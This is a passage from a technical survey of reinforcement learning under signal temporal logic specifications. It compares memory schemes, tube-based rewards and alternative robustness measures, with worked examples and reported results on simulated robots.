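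The larger problem is the number of windows. With m environment states there can be m^τ windows, and Q-learning keeps a separate estimate for each window and action. For example, 25 cells and τ = 5 give 25⁵, or about 9.8 million, windows. Many windows are impossible because the robot can only move to a neighbouring cell; in the 16-cell patrol task, 676 of the 4,096 windows were possible. But the number of possible windows still grows exponentially with τ.

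### Flags instead of windows

Much of the information in a window is irrelevant to the formula. *Deep reinforcement learning under signal temporal logic constraints using Lagrangian relaxation* (Ikemoto and Ushio, 2022) gives the example of a robot that must visit both the region from −2.5 to 0 and the region from 0 to 2.5 within every three steps. Suppose the robot is now at 1.5. If its last four positions were −0.5, 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5, it was last in the left region three steps ago and has to turn back at once. If they were −1.5, −2.5, −0.5 and 1.5, it was there one step ago and has time to spare. To tell these cases apart, the agent only needs to know how long ago it last visited each region.

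Venkataraman, Aksaray and Seiler (2020), in *Tractable Reinforcement Learning of Signal Temporal Logic Objectives*, store this information in flags, one for each temporal formula inside φ. For "eventually", the flag jumps to 1 when the condition holds and then falls by an equal amount at each step until the visit has dropped out of the window. For "always", it rises while the condition holds and returns to 0 when the condition fails. (The update rule in the paper has "min" and "max" the wrong way round. Ikemoto and Ushio print a version that works.)

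The agent's state is now the environment state plus the flags, in a model called an F-MDP. A flag takes as many values as its window has steps. With 25 cells, two flags and τ = 5, there are 25 × 5 × 5 = 625 states instead of 9.8 million. Venkataraman and colleagues timed 10,000 episodes of a patrol task on 36 cells with both kinds of memory:

| Steps allowed between visits | τ | States with flags | Training time with flags | Training time with windows |
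|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 324 | 6 minutes | 21 minutes |
| 4 | 5 | 900 | 18 minutes | 290 minutes |
| 5 | 6 | 1,296 | 24 minutes | Failed, array too large |

The policies learned with flags satisfied the formula in 68%, 82% and 84% of runs, with the lowest rate for the tightest deadline. At τ = 3, the learner with windows needed about ten times as much training to reach similar results.

Flags record whether and when a condition held, but not by how much. The F-MDP therefore uses the yes/no reward, and a near miss such as T2 gets no partial credit. Venkataraman and colleagues left a robustness version to future work. They also kept the sum over windows, the same error bound and the same step in its proof.

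*Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2021) adds one more flag, for the outermost operator. A run satisfies the formula exactly when it ends in a state where this flag equals 1. The satisfaction probability is therefore the probability of ending in such a state, so the method needs no approximate sum and a robot cannot trade one certain violation against several unlikely ones.

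### Satisfying a formula at the lowest cost

A designer may also want the robot to save fuel, as long as it still completes its task. Ikemoto and Ushio treat the formula as a constraint and saving fuel as the objective. They also replace the table of estimates with neural networks, so that positions and actions can be real numbers.

Let J be the expected return for saving fuel and staying in the working area, and J_STL the expected return from the window rewards. The agent maximises J while keeping J_STL above a threshold l. Their method, Lagrangian relaxation, turns this into a single quantity,

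J + κ(J_STL − l),

where the algorithm raises the weight κ while the constraint is unmet and lowers it once it is met. Early in training the agent rarely satisfies the formula, so it has few successes to learn from, and it may settle for saving fuel. Ikemoto and Ushio therefore train it on the formula alone at first and add the fuel cost later.

They tested this on a simulated two-wheeled robot trained for 600,000 steps, the first 300,000 on the formula alone. In the first task, the robot had to visit two regions within every 99 steps, for 900 steps. In the second, it had to reach either region within 450 steps and stay there for 49. Without the formula-only phase, the robot took much longer to meet the threshold on the first task and stayed far below it on the second.

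On the patrol task, a window holds 100 states of three numbers each. A network that took all 300 numbers as input did not improve at all. Flags reduced the input to five numbers, three for the current state and two for the flags, and the robot learned the task. Flags work best if all the intervals inside φ end at the same time. Otherwise the agent also has to store some past states, and the further apart the deadlines are, the more it has to store.

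The threshold is harder to interpret than a satisfaction probability. The rewards are again yes/no, so on the patrol task J_STL is roughly minus the discounted number of failing windows. A threshold of −40 allows a robot to fail for about the first 50 steps and then succeed for the rest of the run, but it also allows other patterns of failure with the same discounted total. The designer has to find a suitable value by trial and error.

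### Scoring a slice of the future

The state doesn't need to include memory if the right action depends only on where the robot is now. In *Structured Reward Shaping using Signal Temporal Logic specifications*, Balakrishnan and Deshmukh keep the state as it is and change only when the agent receives its reward. Their program waits until the agent has taken a fixed number of steps, then gives each state in that slice the robustness of φ from that state to the end of the slice. The outermost operator, "always" or "eventually", has no time limit, and the return replaces it with the sum of the local scores. The scores of states near the end of a slice depend on only a few later states.

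Their first test was to balance a pole on a cart. The usual reward pays 1 for every step on which the pole is nearly upright and the cart is within bounds, and a cart that drifts slowly towards the edge until time runs out collects all of it. Their formula required the pole to stay within 2° of vertical and the cart within 0.5 units of the centre, and also required that the cart's speed should always eventually drop below 0.01. With slices of 15 steps, the agent learned to balance the pole for longer, and did so earlier in training, than an agent with the usual reward. (They combined the margins with sums and products here, not with minimums and maximums.)

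In the second test, a simulated quadrotor had to come within 5 centimetres of a goal in 5 seconds while turning slowly. The controller ran 200 times per second and each slice had 100 steps, so a slice covered half a second, a tenth of the time the formula allows. The score therefore measured how close the drone came in the next half second, which is a useful local signal but no longer the robustness of the formula. The evidence is also weaker than for the cart, because each agent's progress was measured by its own reward, rescaled to a common range. A faster rise on that scale does not show that the drone reached its goals more often.

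This method fails for the robot on the line, as any Markovian reward does, because the position x = 7 does not show whether the robot has already been to A.

### Choosing the times of subgoals

Meng and colleagues attribute the lack of a dense reward to the times that a formula leaves unspecified. "Reach A and reach B within 160 steps" does not specify which region the robot should reach first. Fixing the times, for example A at step 35 and B at step 120, turns the task into a sequence of targets, and the distance to the next target is a natural reward. Their method, TGPO, chooses these times and trains a policy that takes them as input.

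A program first breaks the formula into three kinds of requirement: be in a region at some time, stay in a region for some interval, and avoid a region for some interval. For the robot on the line, these are "x below 2 at time t₁", "x above 8 at time t₁ + t₂" and "x below 10 throughout". The agent's state then includes the time step, the number of subgoals reached so far, a flag for subgoals that require staying, and a flag for each thing to avoid. At each step the agent receives

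- half the margin of the current subgoal;
- 20 for reaching a subgoal, and 20 when all are complete and no constraint has been broken;
- a penalty of between 1.5 and 3.5, depending on the environment, once it has broken a constraint.

It also receives the robustness of the whole formula at the end.

Suppose the program picks step 2 for A and step 5 for C. T2 is in A on time, so C becomes the target, and the margins on the next three steps are −4, −1 and −0.5. The reward rises as the robot approaches C. Neither the automaton's reward on acceptance nor a final score can give this step-by-step feedback. On T3, A remains the target for the whole episode, and the margins are −5, −7, −5, −3 and −1. A visit to A after step 2 would not count because the chosen time has passed. The distance reward is not potential-based shaping, so no theorem guarantees that it leaves the best policy unchanged.

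TGPO still has to choose good times. During training, the agent learns a critic, a network that predicts the return from a given start and set of times. TGPO samples times with a random walk that favours high predicted returns, and mixes them with random times and times that worked well before. On a simulated point robot, this mixture gave a success rate of 89.0%, compared with 80.3% for random times alone and 53.8% for the critic's choices alone. Meng and colleagues suspect that using the critic alone narrows the search too early.

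They also removed parts of the reward and of the memory. The rate was 46.9% with robustness and the penalty for broken constraints, and adding the distance reward raised it to 84.6%. With the distance reward in place, removing the progress flags cut the rate to 47.5%, and removing the time step as well cut it to 11.4%, so the dense reward helped little without memory.

The main comparison used five simulated environments, with ten formulas each and seven training runs per formula. On the point robot, TGPO succeeded in 87.5% of tests, and the best competitor, a learner that stores history, succeeded in 84.1%. TGPO's lead grew with harder dynamics. It succeeded in 86.5% of tests on a quadrotor and 61.6% on a four-legged robot, where most competitors stayed below 10%. For the four-legged robot, a separate policy had already learned to walk to a given point, so each method only had to choose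 the points.

The history-based competitor is called τ-MDP but differs from the method of Aksaray and colleagues. Meng and colleagues gave it the entire trajectory as input and only the final robustness as reward, because a table of windows would not work for continuous positions and 100 steps. The result is therefore evidence about storing history, but does not show how well the window rewards would do. However, the comparison favoured the competitors in the number of attempts. They had ten from each starting point, and only the one with the highest robustness counted, while TGPO had one.

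TGPO handles neither "or" nor "always eventually", so it cannot handle the patrol task that the τ-MDP was built for. In principle, extra variables could pick a branch of each "or" and a time for each repetition, but the search would grow. The largest formulas in the tests required choosing five time points.

### Staying inside a tube

If a program fixes the whole route in advance, and not only the times, the agent needs even less memory. A spatiotemporal tube is a region of the state space that moves and changes size over time, such that every trajectory that stays inside it satisfies the formula. Jagabathula, Sangeerth and Jagtap (2026), in *Tractable Reinforcement Learning for Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, reward the agent for staying near the middle of one. For a ball-shaped tube with centre c(t) and radius r(t), the reward at time t is

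k(r(t) − ‖x − c(t)‖),

where k is a positive constant and ‖x − c(t)‖ is the distance from the centre. The reward is positive inside the tube, negative outside and highest at the centre.

T1 itself can serve as the centre of a tube for the robot on the line. Its robustness is 1, so by Fainekos and Pappas's result every run that stays within less than 1 of it at each step also satisfies the formula. A radius of 0.9 is safe, and with k = 1 the rewards are:

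| Positions | Satisfies the formula | Reward at each position | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 3, 1, 4, 7, 9 (T1) | Yes | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 5.4 |
| 5, 3, 1, 4, 7, 7.5 (T2) | No | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, −0.6 | 3.9 |
| 5, 3, 1, 3, 6, 9 | Yes | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, −0.1, −0.1, 0.9 | 3.4 |
| 5, 7, 9, 7, 5, 3 (T3) | No | 0.9, −3.1, −7.1, −2.1, −1.1, −5.1 | −17.6 |

The example also shows the basis for the claim that the method covers all of STL. Any trajectory that satisfies a formula with a positive margin has a tube around it, however deeply the operators are nested. For an "or", the tube goes through one of the options. The agent needs to know only its state and the time. It doesn't need to remember whether it has been to A, because a robot still inside the tube at step 4 has already been there.

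*Funnel-based Reward Shaping for Signal Temporal Logic Tasks in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) had already used a policy that depends on time. It keeps the robustness score itself within bounds that tighten as time passes, and it covers only a fragment of STL. The methods compare as follows:

| Method | Memory added to the state | Formulas |
|---|---|---|
| Aksaray and colleagues | The last τ − 1 states | Two temporal layers, outermost "eventually" or "always" |
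| Venkataraman and colleagues | One flag per inner temporal formula | Two temporal layers, outermost "eventually" or "always" |
| Ikemoto and Ushio | Flags, plus past states if deadlines differ | Two temporal layers, outermost "eventually" or "always" |
| Balakrishnan and Deshmukh | None | Outermost "always" or "eventually" without a time limit |
| Meng and colleagues | Time, progress and constraint flags | Any nesting, without "or" and "always eventually" |
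| Jagabathula and colleagues | Time | All of STL, given a tube |

Using so little memory means that the agent learns one particular solution. In the example, the third run strays from the planned route on the way to C, so it earns less than T2, even though it completes the task and T2 fails. This does no harm if the robot can follow the centre of the tube, since doing so earns the most. But the definition of a tube does not require that the robot be able to follow it. If the robot's motors are too weak or random disturbances push it off course, the policy with the highest return may fail the task.

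For box-shaped tubes, the reward is the sum of the margins in each dimension of the state, so a robot that has left the tube can still earn a positive reward if it is slightly outside in one dimension and well inside in another.

Finding the tube is a separate problem. *Approximation-free Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications using Spatiotemporal Tubes* (Das, Choudhury and Jagtap, 2025) writes the formula as an optimisation problem whose conditions must hold throughout the tube, then solves a version with a finite number of sampled conditions, with a guarantee that the result is correct. *Control Barrier Functions for the Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Tasks* (2025), by the same three researchers, uses tubes for general STL formulas. Both papers steer the system with control laws derived from the tube, without learning. Jagabathula and colleagues turned to learning because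 such controllers can require more force than the motors can produce, and many do not work for systems such as a wheeled robot that cannot move sideways.

They tested the reward on three simulated systems with soft actor-critic:

| System | Task | Time to build the tube | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robot | Stay in one region from 15 to 20 seconds, reach another between 33 and 35, avoid two obstacles | About 1 minute | About 1 hour |
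| Cart with a pole | Swing the pole up within 5 seconds and keep it up while the cart visits two regions on schedule | About 25 seconds | About 15 minutes |
| Spacecraft | Reach either of two regions between 7 and 8 seconds, then a third between 14 and 15, avoid an obstacle | 0.91 seconds | About 15 minutes |

The spacecraft stayed within its control effort limit, which the earlier tube controller exceeded on the same task. The paper shows example runs that satisfy the formula for all three systems. It gives no success rates over repeated trials and compares its method with other learning methods only by their features, so it has no measurement comparable to TGPO's.

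The cart briefly left its tube between 10 and 12 seconds, when it was supposed to be in the first region, but it returned, and the researchers count the run as a success. A controller derived directly from the tube might have broken down, because its equations can become undefined outside the boundary. The learned policy still had a reward that pointed back to the centre. But the tube's guarantee applies only to runs that never leave it, and a penalty in the reward does not ensure that the cart stays inside. Jagabathula and colleagues acknowledge that such an exit near an obstacle could mean a collision.

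## How robustness can mislead a learner

The tube reward was higher for T2, which failed, than for a run that completed the task. Rewards based on the formula's own robustness can also rank a worse policy above a better one. The minimum can leave out most of what the robot does, a policy with a high average margin can have a low chance of success, and a sum of scores over time can be higher for waiting than for finishing.

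### One margin hides the others

Before training the Baxter to place toast, Li and colleagues manually rescaled the gripper's margins. A simplified version of the task shows why. The hand must at some moment be within 0.03 metres of the slot while the gripper is open past 90 on its scale of 0 to 100. If d is the distance in metres and g is the gripper's position, the margins are 0.03 − d and g − 90.

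| Situation | Hand's margin | Gripper's margin | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand half a metre away, gripper closed | −0.47 | −90 | −90 |
| Hand 0.01 m from the slot, gripper closed | 0.02 | −90 | −90 |
| Hand half a metre away, gripper fully open | −0.47 | 10 | −0.47 |
| Hand 0.01 m from the slot, gripper fully open | 0.02 | 10 | 0.02 |

While the gripper is closed, moving the hand all the way to the slot does not change the score. When the hand is half a metre away, its position affects the score only once the gripper is more than 89.5% open. Dividing the gripper's margin by 100 lowers this threshold to 43%. Rescaling reduces the problem, but the designer has to decide how many centimetres of distance should count as much as one point of gripper opening.

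Masking also occurs when the units match. If two margins are both −1 and the robot improves one of them to 0, the minimum is still −1. Varnai and Dimarogonas (2020), in *On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks*, call this the shadowing problem. A learner that explores by trying small variations gets no signal that improving one margin was useful.

Li and colleagues considered this focus on the worst margin an advantage in the toast task, where avoiding the toaster matters only when the hand is about to touch it. A minimum also prevents one part of the task from compensating for another. A run with a safety margin of −1 and a progress margin of 5 has a higher sum than a run with margins of 1 and 1, but a lower minimum. Li and colleagues also acknowledged that if one margin changes on a different scale from the others, the agent may work only on that part of the task. They left automatic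 normalisation to future work.

*Arithmetic-Geometric Mean Robustness for Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta, 2019) normalises every signal to the range from −1 to 1, which requires knowing each signal's limits. Dhonthi, Schillinger and colleagues point out that the limits of a robot arm's workspace are hard to obtain (*Study of Signal Temporal Logic Robustness Metrics for Robotic Tasks Optimization*, 2021).

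Another option is to split the task into separate specifications. In *Training Agents to Satisfy Timed and Untimed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, Hamilton, Robinette and Johnson (2022) present STLGym, a tool that converts specifications into rewards and lets the user set weights, which are 1 by default. They report that agents trained with STLGym satisfied specifications better than agents trained with traditional rewards. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (Hamilton, 2022) uses a pendulum and a cart with a pole as examples, and includes a case study on separating and scaling specifications.

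Adding separate scores removes the masking but brings back the problem of choosing weights. For the robot on the line, the margin of "x above 8" is x − 8 and the margin of "x below 10" is 10 − x. With equal weights, the sum is 2 at every position, so the robot gets no guidance from it.

### A high average with a low chance of success

Robustness is positive exactly when a run succeeds (leaving aside scores of 0), but a learner maximises its average over many runs. Suppose it can choose between two policies:

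| Policy | Robustness of its runs | Satisfaction probability | Expected robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | Always 0.1 | 100% | 0.1 |
| Risky | 2 in 40% of runs, −0.5 in the rest | 40% | 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5 |

The learner will choose the risky policy, even though that policy fails more often than it succeeds. Better exploration or more training would only make this choice more certain.

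One fix is to stop rewarding margin beyond what the task needs. The learning algorithm that Varnai and Dimarogonas use minimises a separate quantity, such as energy use, plus a penalty for negative robustness only. The reliable policy then has no penalty and the risky one has an expected penalty of 0.3. But the penalty depends on how badly runs fail as well as how often. A policy that fails half the time by 0.1 has an expected penalty of 0.05, while one that fails a tenth of the time by 1 has an expected penalty of 0.1, so the penalty favours the policy that fails five times as often.

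Yes/no rewards can avoid this, but in Aksaray and colleagues' patrol experiment they led to fewer successes than robustness rewards did. A reward with the wrong optimum can therefore produce the better policy when training is limited.

Sometimes the designer does want margin, usually to protect against disturbances, the reason Zhao and Campos (2021) give in *Reinforcement Learning Agent Training with Goals for Real World Tasks*. Suppose positions on the real robot differ from those in the simulator by up to 0.3. The reliable policy's margin of 0.1 is then too small to guarantee success, and the policy might fail every time. The risky policy's good runs have a margin of 2, so it still succeeds at least 40% of the time.

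Zhao and Campos also consider tasks such as maximising profit while maintaining the quality of a product. In these tasks, the threshold in the formula is the minimum the designer will accept, and a higher value is always better. They therefore let the episode continue after the agent meets the goal, and note that robustness can keep rising after the success rate reaches 100%.

Because the two quantities can differ so much, an average score is a poor summary of a policy. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) recommends robustness as a measure of a policy's quality and plots the score of every run for six policies. The scores cluster around 80 and around 0. A policy with half its runs in each cluster would have a mean score of about 40, although almost none of its runs would score near 40.

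### Waiting can pay more than finishing

Methods that give a reward at every step usually add up scores that the formula would combine with a maximum or minimum. Suppose the robot on the line receives the margin of its current target at each step, first for A (x below 2) and then, once it has been there, for C (x above 8). The table compares T1 with a run that stops just outside A:

| Positions | Reward at each step | Sum | Robustness of the formula |
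|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 3, 1, 4, 7, 9 (T1) | −3, −1, 1, −4, −1, 1 | −7 | 1 |
| 5, 3, 2.1, 2.1, 2.1, 2.1 | −3, −1, −0.1, −0.1, −0.1, −0.1 | −4.4 | −3 |

T1 completes the task but earns less than the waiting run. When the robot enters A, its target becomes C, which is far away, so progress lowers its reward. A robot that waits at 2.1 avoids this loss. If the episode were three steps longer and the robot stayed at x = 9 after T1, it would earn 1 on each extra step and overtake the waiting run. The ranking therefore depends on the episode's length, which does not appear in the formula.

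A bonus for each completed subgoal can correct this. Meng and colleagues give a bonus of 20 per subgoal, so T1 would gain at least 40 and the robot outside A would gain nothing. On a longer journey the losses would be larger, and a fixed bonus might no longer offset them. Potential-based shaping avoids the problem by rewarding changes in the margin instead of the margin itself, so waiting adds no extra reward.

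Sums can also rank runs wrongly under a safety rule. A run with safety margins of 5, 5, 5, 5 and −1 breaks the rule but has a sum of 19, while a run with a margin of 1 at all five steps satisfies the rule and has a sum of only 5.

In *Reward Generation for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning from Formal Specifications*, Singh and Saha (2025) state that they aim to maximise the expected robustness of a whole run, but their algorithm maximises the expected sum of robustness scores over short windows. For their tasks, in which a robot has to keep moving forward without falling, the sum may be closer to what a designer wants, because it rewards good movement throughout the run. The sum is less suitable for a task that the robot has to complete only once.

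### Other ways to combine margins

Much of the work on these faults replaces the minimum and maximum. Varnai and Dimarogonas explain that a new rule for "and" is enough to define the other operators, because "or" follows from "and" and "not", "always" is an "and" over time steps, and "eventually" is an "or" over time steps. In the formulas below, ρ₁ to ρₙ are the margins that "and" combines.

**Smooth approximation.** The log-sum-exp rule (LSE), which Aksaray and colleagues used for the outermost operator, can replace every minimum with

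−(1/β) log(exp(−βρ₁) + … + exp(−βρₙ)).

This function is smooth, so an algorithm can follow its gradient, but it is not sound. With β = 1, two margins of 0.5 give −0.19, so a run that satisfies both conditions gets a negative score. With β = 10, they give 0.43. For "or" and "eventually", the error is in the opposite direction, so a run that fails can get a positive score. Mehdipour and colleagues note that a positive score therefore guarantees success only above a certain threshold. Dhonthi and colleagues describe a later version by Gilpin and colleagues that is also smooth but gives a positive score only if the run satisfies the formula.

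**Arithmetic-geometric mean (AGM).** Mehdipour and colleagues use two kinds of average. If all the normalised margins are positive, the score is

((1 + ρ₁) × … × (1 + ρₙ))^(1/n) − 1.

Otherwise the score is the sum of the negative margins divided by n. Margins of 0.2 and 0.2 give 0.2, while 0.2 and 0.8 give 0.47, so improving either margin raises the score. Mehdipour and colleagues proved that this score is sound, and *Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2019) extends the definition and the proof to continuous time.

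AGM robustness has two side effects. First, the score jumps at the boundary between failure and success. If one margin is 0.5 and the other rises from just below 0 to just above it, the score goes from about 0 to 0.22. Second, the score for "eventually" increases with a longer stay in the region, although the formula requires only one visit. Over four steps with margins of −0.5, 0.4, −0.5 and −0.5, the score is 0.1. If the robot also stays in the region for the last two steps, with a margin of 0.4 on each, the score is 0.3.

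Cumulative versions of robustness add up scores over time instead of taking the best or worst one. In the simplest form, "eventually φ" has the score ρ(φ, 0) + … + ρ(φ, T). Margins of −1, −1 and 1 then give a score of −1, although φ holds at the last step. Varnai and Dimarogonas note that the cumulative definitions in earlier work give up soundness for easier optimisation.

Varnai and Dimarogonas proved that no rule for "and" can be sound, smooth everywhere and idempotent at once. A rule is idempotent if combining equal margins gives that same margin. Suppose one margin is 0 and the other is positive. A small change in the first margin decides whether the run succeeds, so a sound and continuous score must be exactly 0 there. If both margins start at 0 and only one rises, the score therefore stays at 0. A smooth score must then also stay almost flat when both rise slightly together. But idempotence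 requires two margins of 0.01 to give a score of 0.01.

They therefore allowed corners where two margins tie for the lowest. Let m be the lowest margin, let dᵢ = (ρᵢ − m)/m, and let ν be a positive constant. Their score is

- Σ ρᵢ exp(−νdᵢ) / Σ exp(−νdᵢ) if m is positive;
- Σ m exp(dᵢ) exp(νdᵢ) / Σ exp(νdᵢ) if m is negative;
- 0 if m is 0.

The lowest margin has the most weight, and a larger ν brings the score closer to the ordinary minimum. The score is sound, and doubling all the margins doubles it, but this scaling property does not help when only one predicate has the wrong units. With ν = 3, two margins of −1 give a score of −1. Raising one of them to −0.5 raises the score to −0.93, but raising it further to 0 lowers the score to −0.97. Varnai and Dimarogonas proved that any rule with all the properties they wanted must behave like this, so a learner can lose reward by improving one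 part of the task a lot.

**Smoothened summation-subtraction (SSS).** Singh and Saha gave up soundness instead. If δ is the gap between the largest and smallest margins, their score is

(ρ₁ + … + ρₙ − δ erf(μδ)) / n,

where erf is the error function, which rises from 0 towards 1 as its input grows. They also replace δ with a smooth approximation. The score is an average with a deduction for imbalance. With μ = 0.3, margins of −0.2 and 1 give 0.17, while 0.1 and 0.1 give 0.1. The learner would therefore prefer a run that violates the formula to one that satisfies it.

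Singh and Saha argue that this loss of soundness does not matter in a reward, because a specification too strict for any run to satisfy may still lead the robot to good behaviour. A reward does not need to be positive for successful runs, but in this example the loss of soundness also changes which of two runs scores higher.

| Rule for "and" | Sound | Rises when one of several equal margins rises | Smooth |
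|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | Yes | No | No |
| Log-sum-exp | No | Yes | Yes |
| Arithmetic-geometric mean | Yes | Yes | No |
| Varnai and Dimarogonas | Yes | Yes | Except where the lowest margins tie |
| Singh and Saha | No | Yes | Yes |

Dhonthi et al. and Singh and Saha both list log-sum-exp as failing the test in the third column. But under its formula, a small increase in one of n equal margins raises the score by 1/n of that increase.

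None of these rules removes the conflict between average margin and success rate. Soundness concerns the sign of a single run's score, and ordinary robustness, which is already sound, still favoured the risky policy.

### Experiments with the alternatives

Varnai and Dimarogonas tested three rules on a simulated robot that had to visit two small circles, each at least once in every 4 seconds, while using little energy. There were two candidate routes, and one would have required the robot to exceed its speed limit. A controller could guide the robot's exploration towards the feasible route strongly, weakly or not at all. They ran each combination 25 times and counted how often the learner found a feasible solution:

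| Rule | No guidance | Weak guidance | Strong guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 84% | 100% | 100% |
| Arithmetic-geometric mean | 48% | 28% | 92% |
| Varnai and Dimarogonas | 60% | 100% | 100% |

Their rule satisfied the task 20–25% sooner than the minimum. But this comparison includes only successful runs, and without guidance their rule succeeded in 15 of 25 runs, compared with 21 for the minimum. They attribute the poor results of the arithmetic-geometric mean partly to its jumps, which their learning algorithm handles badly. They call the results preliminary, and the study covers only one task.

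Dhonthi and colleagues compared six versions of the robustness score on a simulated seven-jointed arm that had to reach three regions during set time intervals. Instead of reinforcement learning, they used two general-purpose optimisers to adjust nine numbers that set the timing and positions of the arm's movements, with a standard budget of 60 trials of about 25 minutes each. With Bayesian optimisation, the share of trials that satisfied the formula was 29.9% for the version by Gilpin and colleagues, 27.4% for that of Varnai and Dimarogonas, 20.0% for the arithmetic-geometric mean, 12.7% for the ordinary minimum and 10.0% for log-sum-exp. With the other optimiser, CMA-ES, no version exceeded 6.7%, so the choice of optimiser mattered at least as much as the choice of score.

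Singh and Saha ran the largest comparison, on six standard simulated robots that had to move forward. For the one-legged hopper, the formula required a speed above 0.5 at some point in the next 15 steps, and a safe height and angle for 20 steps. They trained a controller for each robot and rule with soft actor-critic and tested it with 100 random seeds. These are the average distances covered:

| Robot | Minimum | Arithmetic-geometric mean | Log-sum-exp | Varnai and Dimarogonas | Singh and Saha |
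|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 307.7 | 406.3 | 111.9 | 471.3 | 541.9 |
| Hopper | 12.1 | 12.7 | 0.0 | 14.0 | 17.3 |
| Ant | 35.0 | 40.0 | 0.3 | 38.6 | 85.0 |
| Walker | 8.6 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −4.5 | 18.7 |
| Swimmer | −1.6 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 7.2 |
| Humanoid | 6.7 | 18.4 | 2.3 | 7.9 | 26.8 |

Their rule produced the fastest robot in every case. With it, each of the five robots that had a safety requirement also met that requirement in 99 or 100 of the 100 tests. The ordinary minimum produced robots that were just as safe but slower, as one would expect from masking. The safety margins have upper limits, so once the robot is fast enough, they determine the minimum and extra speed no longer raises it.

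The formulas, however, do not require distance. Any speed above the threshold satisfies the hopper's formula, but a score that averages margins rewards more speed. Singh and Saha also measured the average margin with ordinary robustness, and there the minimum did better than their rule on the walker (0.71 against 0.59) and slightly better on the ant and the humanoid.

The comparison with log-sum-exp is weak evidence about smooth approximations in general. Singh and Saha set β = 1, which allows an error of up to log 21, or about 3, for an "always" over 21 steps, while the hopper's angle margin can never be more than 1. They also tuned their own rule in experiments on these robots but took the other rules' settings from earlier papers.

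The 100 seeds measure how much a trained controller varies between tests, but not how much the results would vary if training were repeated, which may be a lot. The paper also reports a distance of 416 for the HalfCheetah with the same rule after a million training steps, less than the 471 for the rule of Varnai and Dimarogonas.

Singh and Saha also varied the threshold for forward progress in the hopper's formula, using a slightly shorter time limit. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.5 increased the distance from 15.9 to 20.7, because the robot had to do more for the same reward. With a threshold of 1 or 2, the robot violated the safety rule in all 100 tests and made no progress. This is evidence against their argument that an overly strict specification can still lead to good behaviour, at least for this robot.

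## Automata that pay robustness on their transitions

A plain automaton records what the agent has already done, but not how far it is from the next transition. Robustness can measure that distance but keeps no record of past steps, so a designer can combine the two in one reward. Li, Serlin and colleagues (2019) developed such a reward for TLTL formulas in *A formal methods approach to interpretable reinforcement learning for robotic planning*. The agent receives it on every step instead of once per episode.

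### Margins on the guards

Software first converts the formula into a finite-state predicate automaton. This works like the automata for LTLf, but its guards contain predicates instead of propositions. No guard contains a temporal operator, so a program can calculate a guard's robustness from the current state alone. For the robot on the line, the guards and their margins are:

| Transition | Guard | Robustness at x |
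|---|---|---|
| Start to A seen | x < 2 and x < 10 | 2 − x |
| A seen to accepted | x > 8 and x < 10 | The smaller of x − 8 and 10 − x |
| Start or A seen to trap | x ≥ 10 | x − 10 |

After each move, the program calculates the robustness, at the new position, of the guard on each transition from the current automaton state to another state. It leaves out transitions that lead to a trap, and the highest remaining value is the reward. If the robot may visit either of two regions next, the reward depends on the nearer one. The reward is Markovian over pairs of an environment state and an automaton state, so standard learning algorithms can use it.

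Some predicates are outside the agent's control. A robot that serves food, for example, has to wait for a customer but cannot affect whether one arrives. If this predicate had the lowest margin in a guard, the reward would not reflect the robot's progress on the others. The designer therefore marks which predicates the agent can affect, and the reward is meant to ignore the rest. The printed formula, however, gives a predicate outside the agent's control a margin of 0, so the reward for a guard that contains one can never exceed 0. If the next transition depends only on such predicates, the reward is minus the size of the robot's action, so the robot learns to keep still while it waits.

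The designer can also add general facts to the formula, such as "the gripper is never open and closed at the same time", to remove transitions that cannot happen. For the robot on the line, such a fact removes the direct transition from "start" to "accepted".

The program passes the guards of trap transitions to a separate safety controller, which uses control barrier functions, a technique from control engineering. The controller tracks the distance to a violation, here h = 10 − x. Before each move, it makes the smallest correction to the learned action that keeps the next value of h at or above (1 − α) times the current one, where α is a constant between 0 and 1. With α = 0.5, a robot at x = 7 has h = 3 and must keep h at or above 1.5. If the learned action would take the robot to 9, the controller shortens the move so that it stops at 8.5. The limits change with the automaton state. For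 example, if the formula forbids visiting C before A, the controller blocks C until the robot has been to A. The controller needs a model of how the robot moves, and Li and colleagues used a simple linear one.

### The drop after progress

If the automaton changes state as soon as the robot arrives in a region, the rewards for the three trajectories, and for a run that stops just outside A, are:

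| Positions | Reward on each move | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 3, 1, 4, 7, 9 (T1) | −1, 1, −4, −1, 1 | −4 |
| 5, 3, 1, 4, 7, 7.5 (T2) | −1, 1, −4, −1, −0.5 | −5.5 |
| 5, 7, 9, 7, 5, 3 (T3) | −5, −7, −5, −3, −1 | −21 |
| 5, 3, 2.1, 2.1, 2.1, 2.1 | −1, −0.1, −0.1, −0.1, −0.1 | −1.4 |

(Read literally, the paper's formulas change the automaton state one step later, which would make T1's third reward −2.)

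The reward ranks T1, T2 and T3 in a sensible order and gives the agent useful feedback on every move. But like other rewards based on the distance to the current target, it penalizes progress. On T1 it falls from 1 to −4 just after the robot reaches A, and the robot that waits at 2.1 ends up with a higher sum.

A longer episode corrects this only slowly. Once T1 reaches the accepting state, the robot receives 0 for standing still, while the waiting robot loses 0.1 on every step. T1's total reward equals that of waiting after 26 more steps, or after 296 if the robot waits at 2.01 instead. Discounting makes the problem worse because the penalty for leaving A comes before the penalties that leaving avoids.

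### Two robots make hot dogs

Li and colleagues tested the method on a cooking task with two robots. A Jaco arm had to turn on a grill, cook a sausage, put it in a bun, add ketchup and turn the grill off. A Baxter had to serve the hot dog, but only after detecting both a finished hot dog and a customer. The cooking automaton had 22 nodes and 43 edges, and the serving automaton had 8 nodes and 22 edges.

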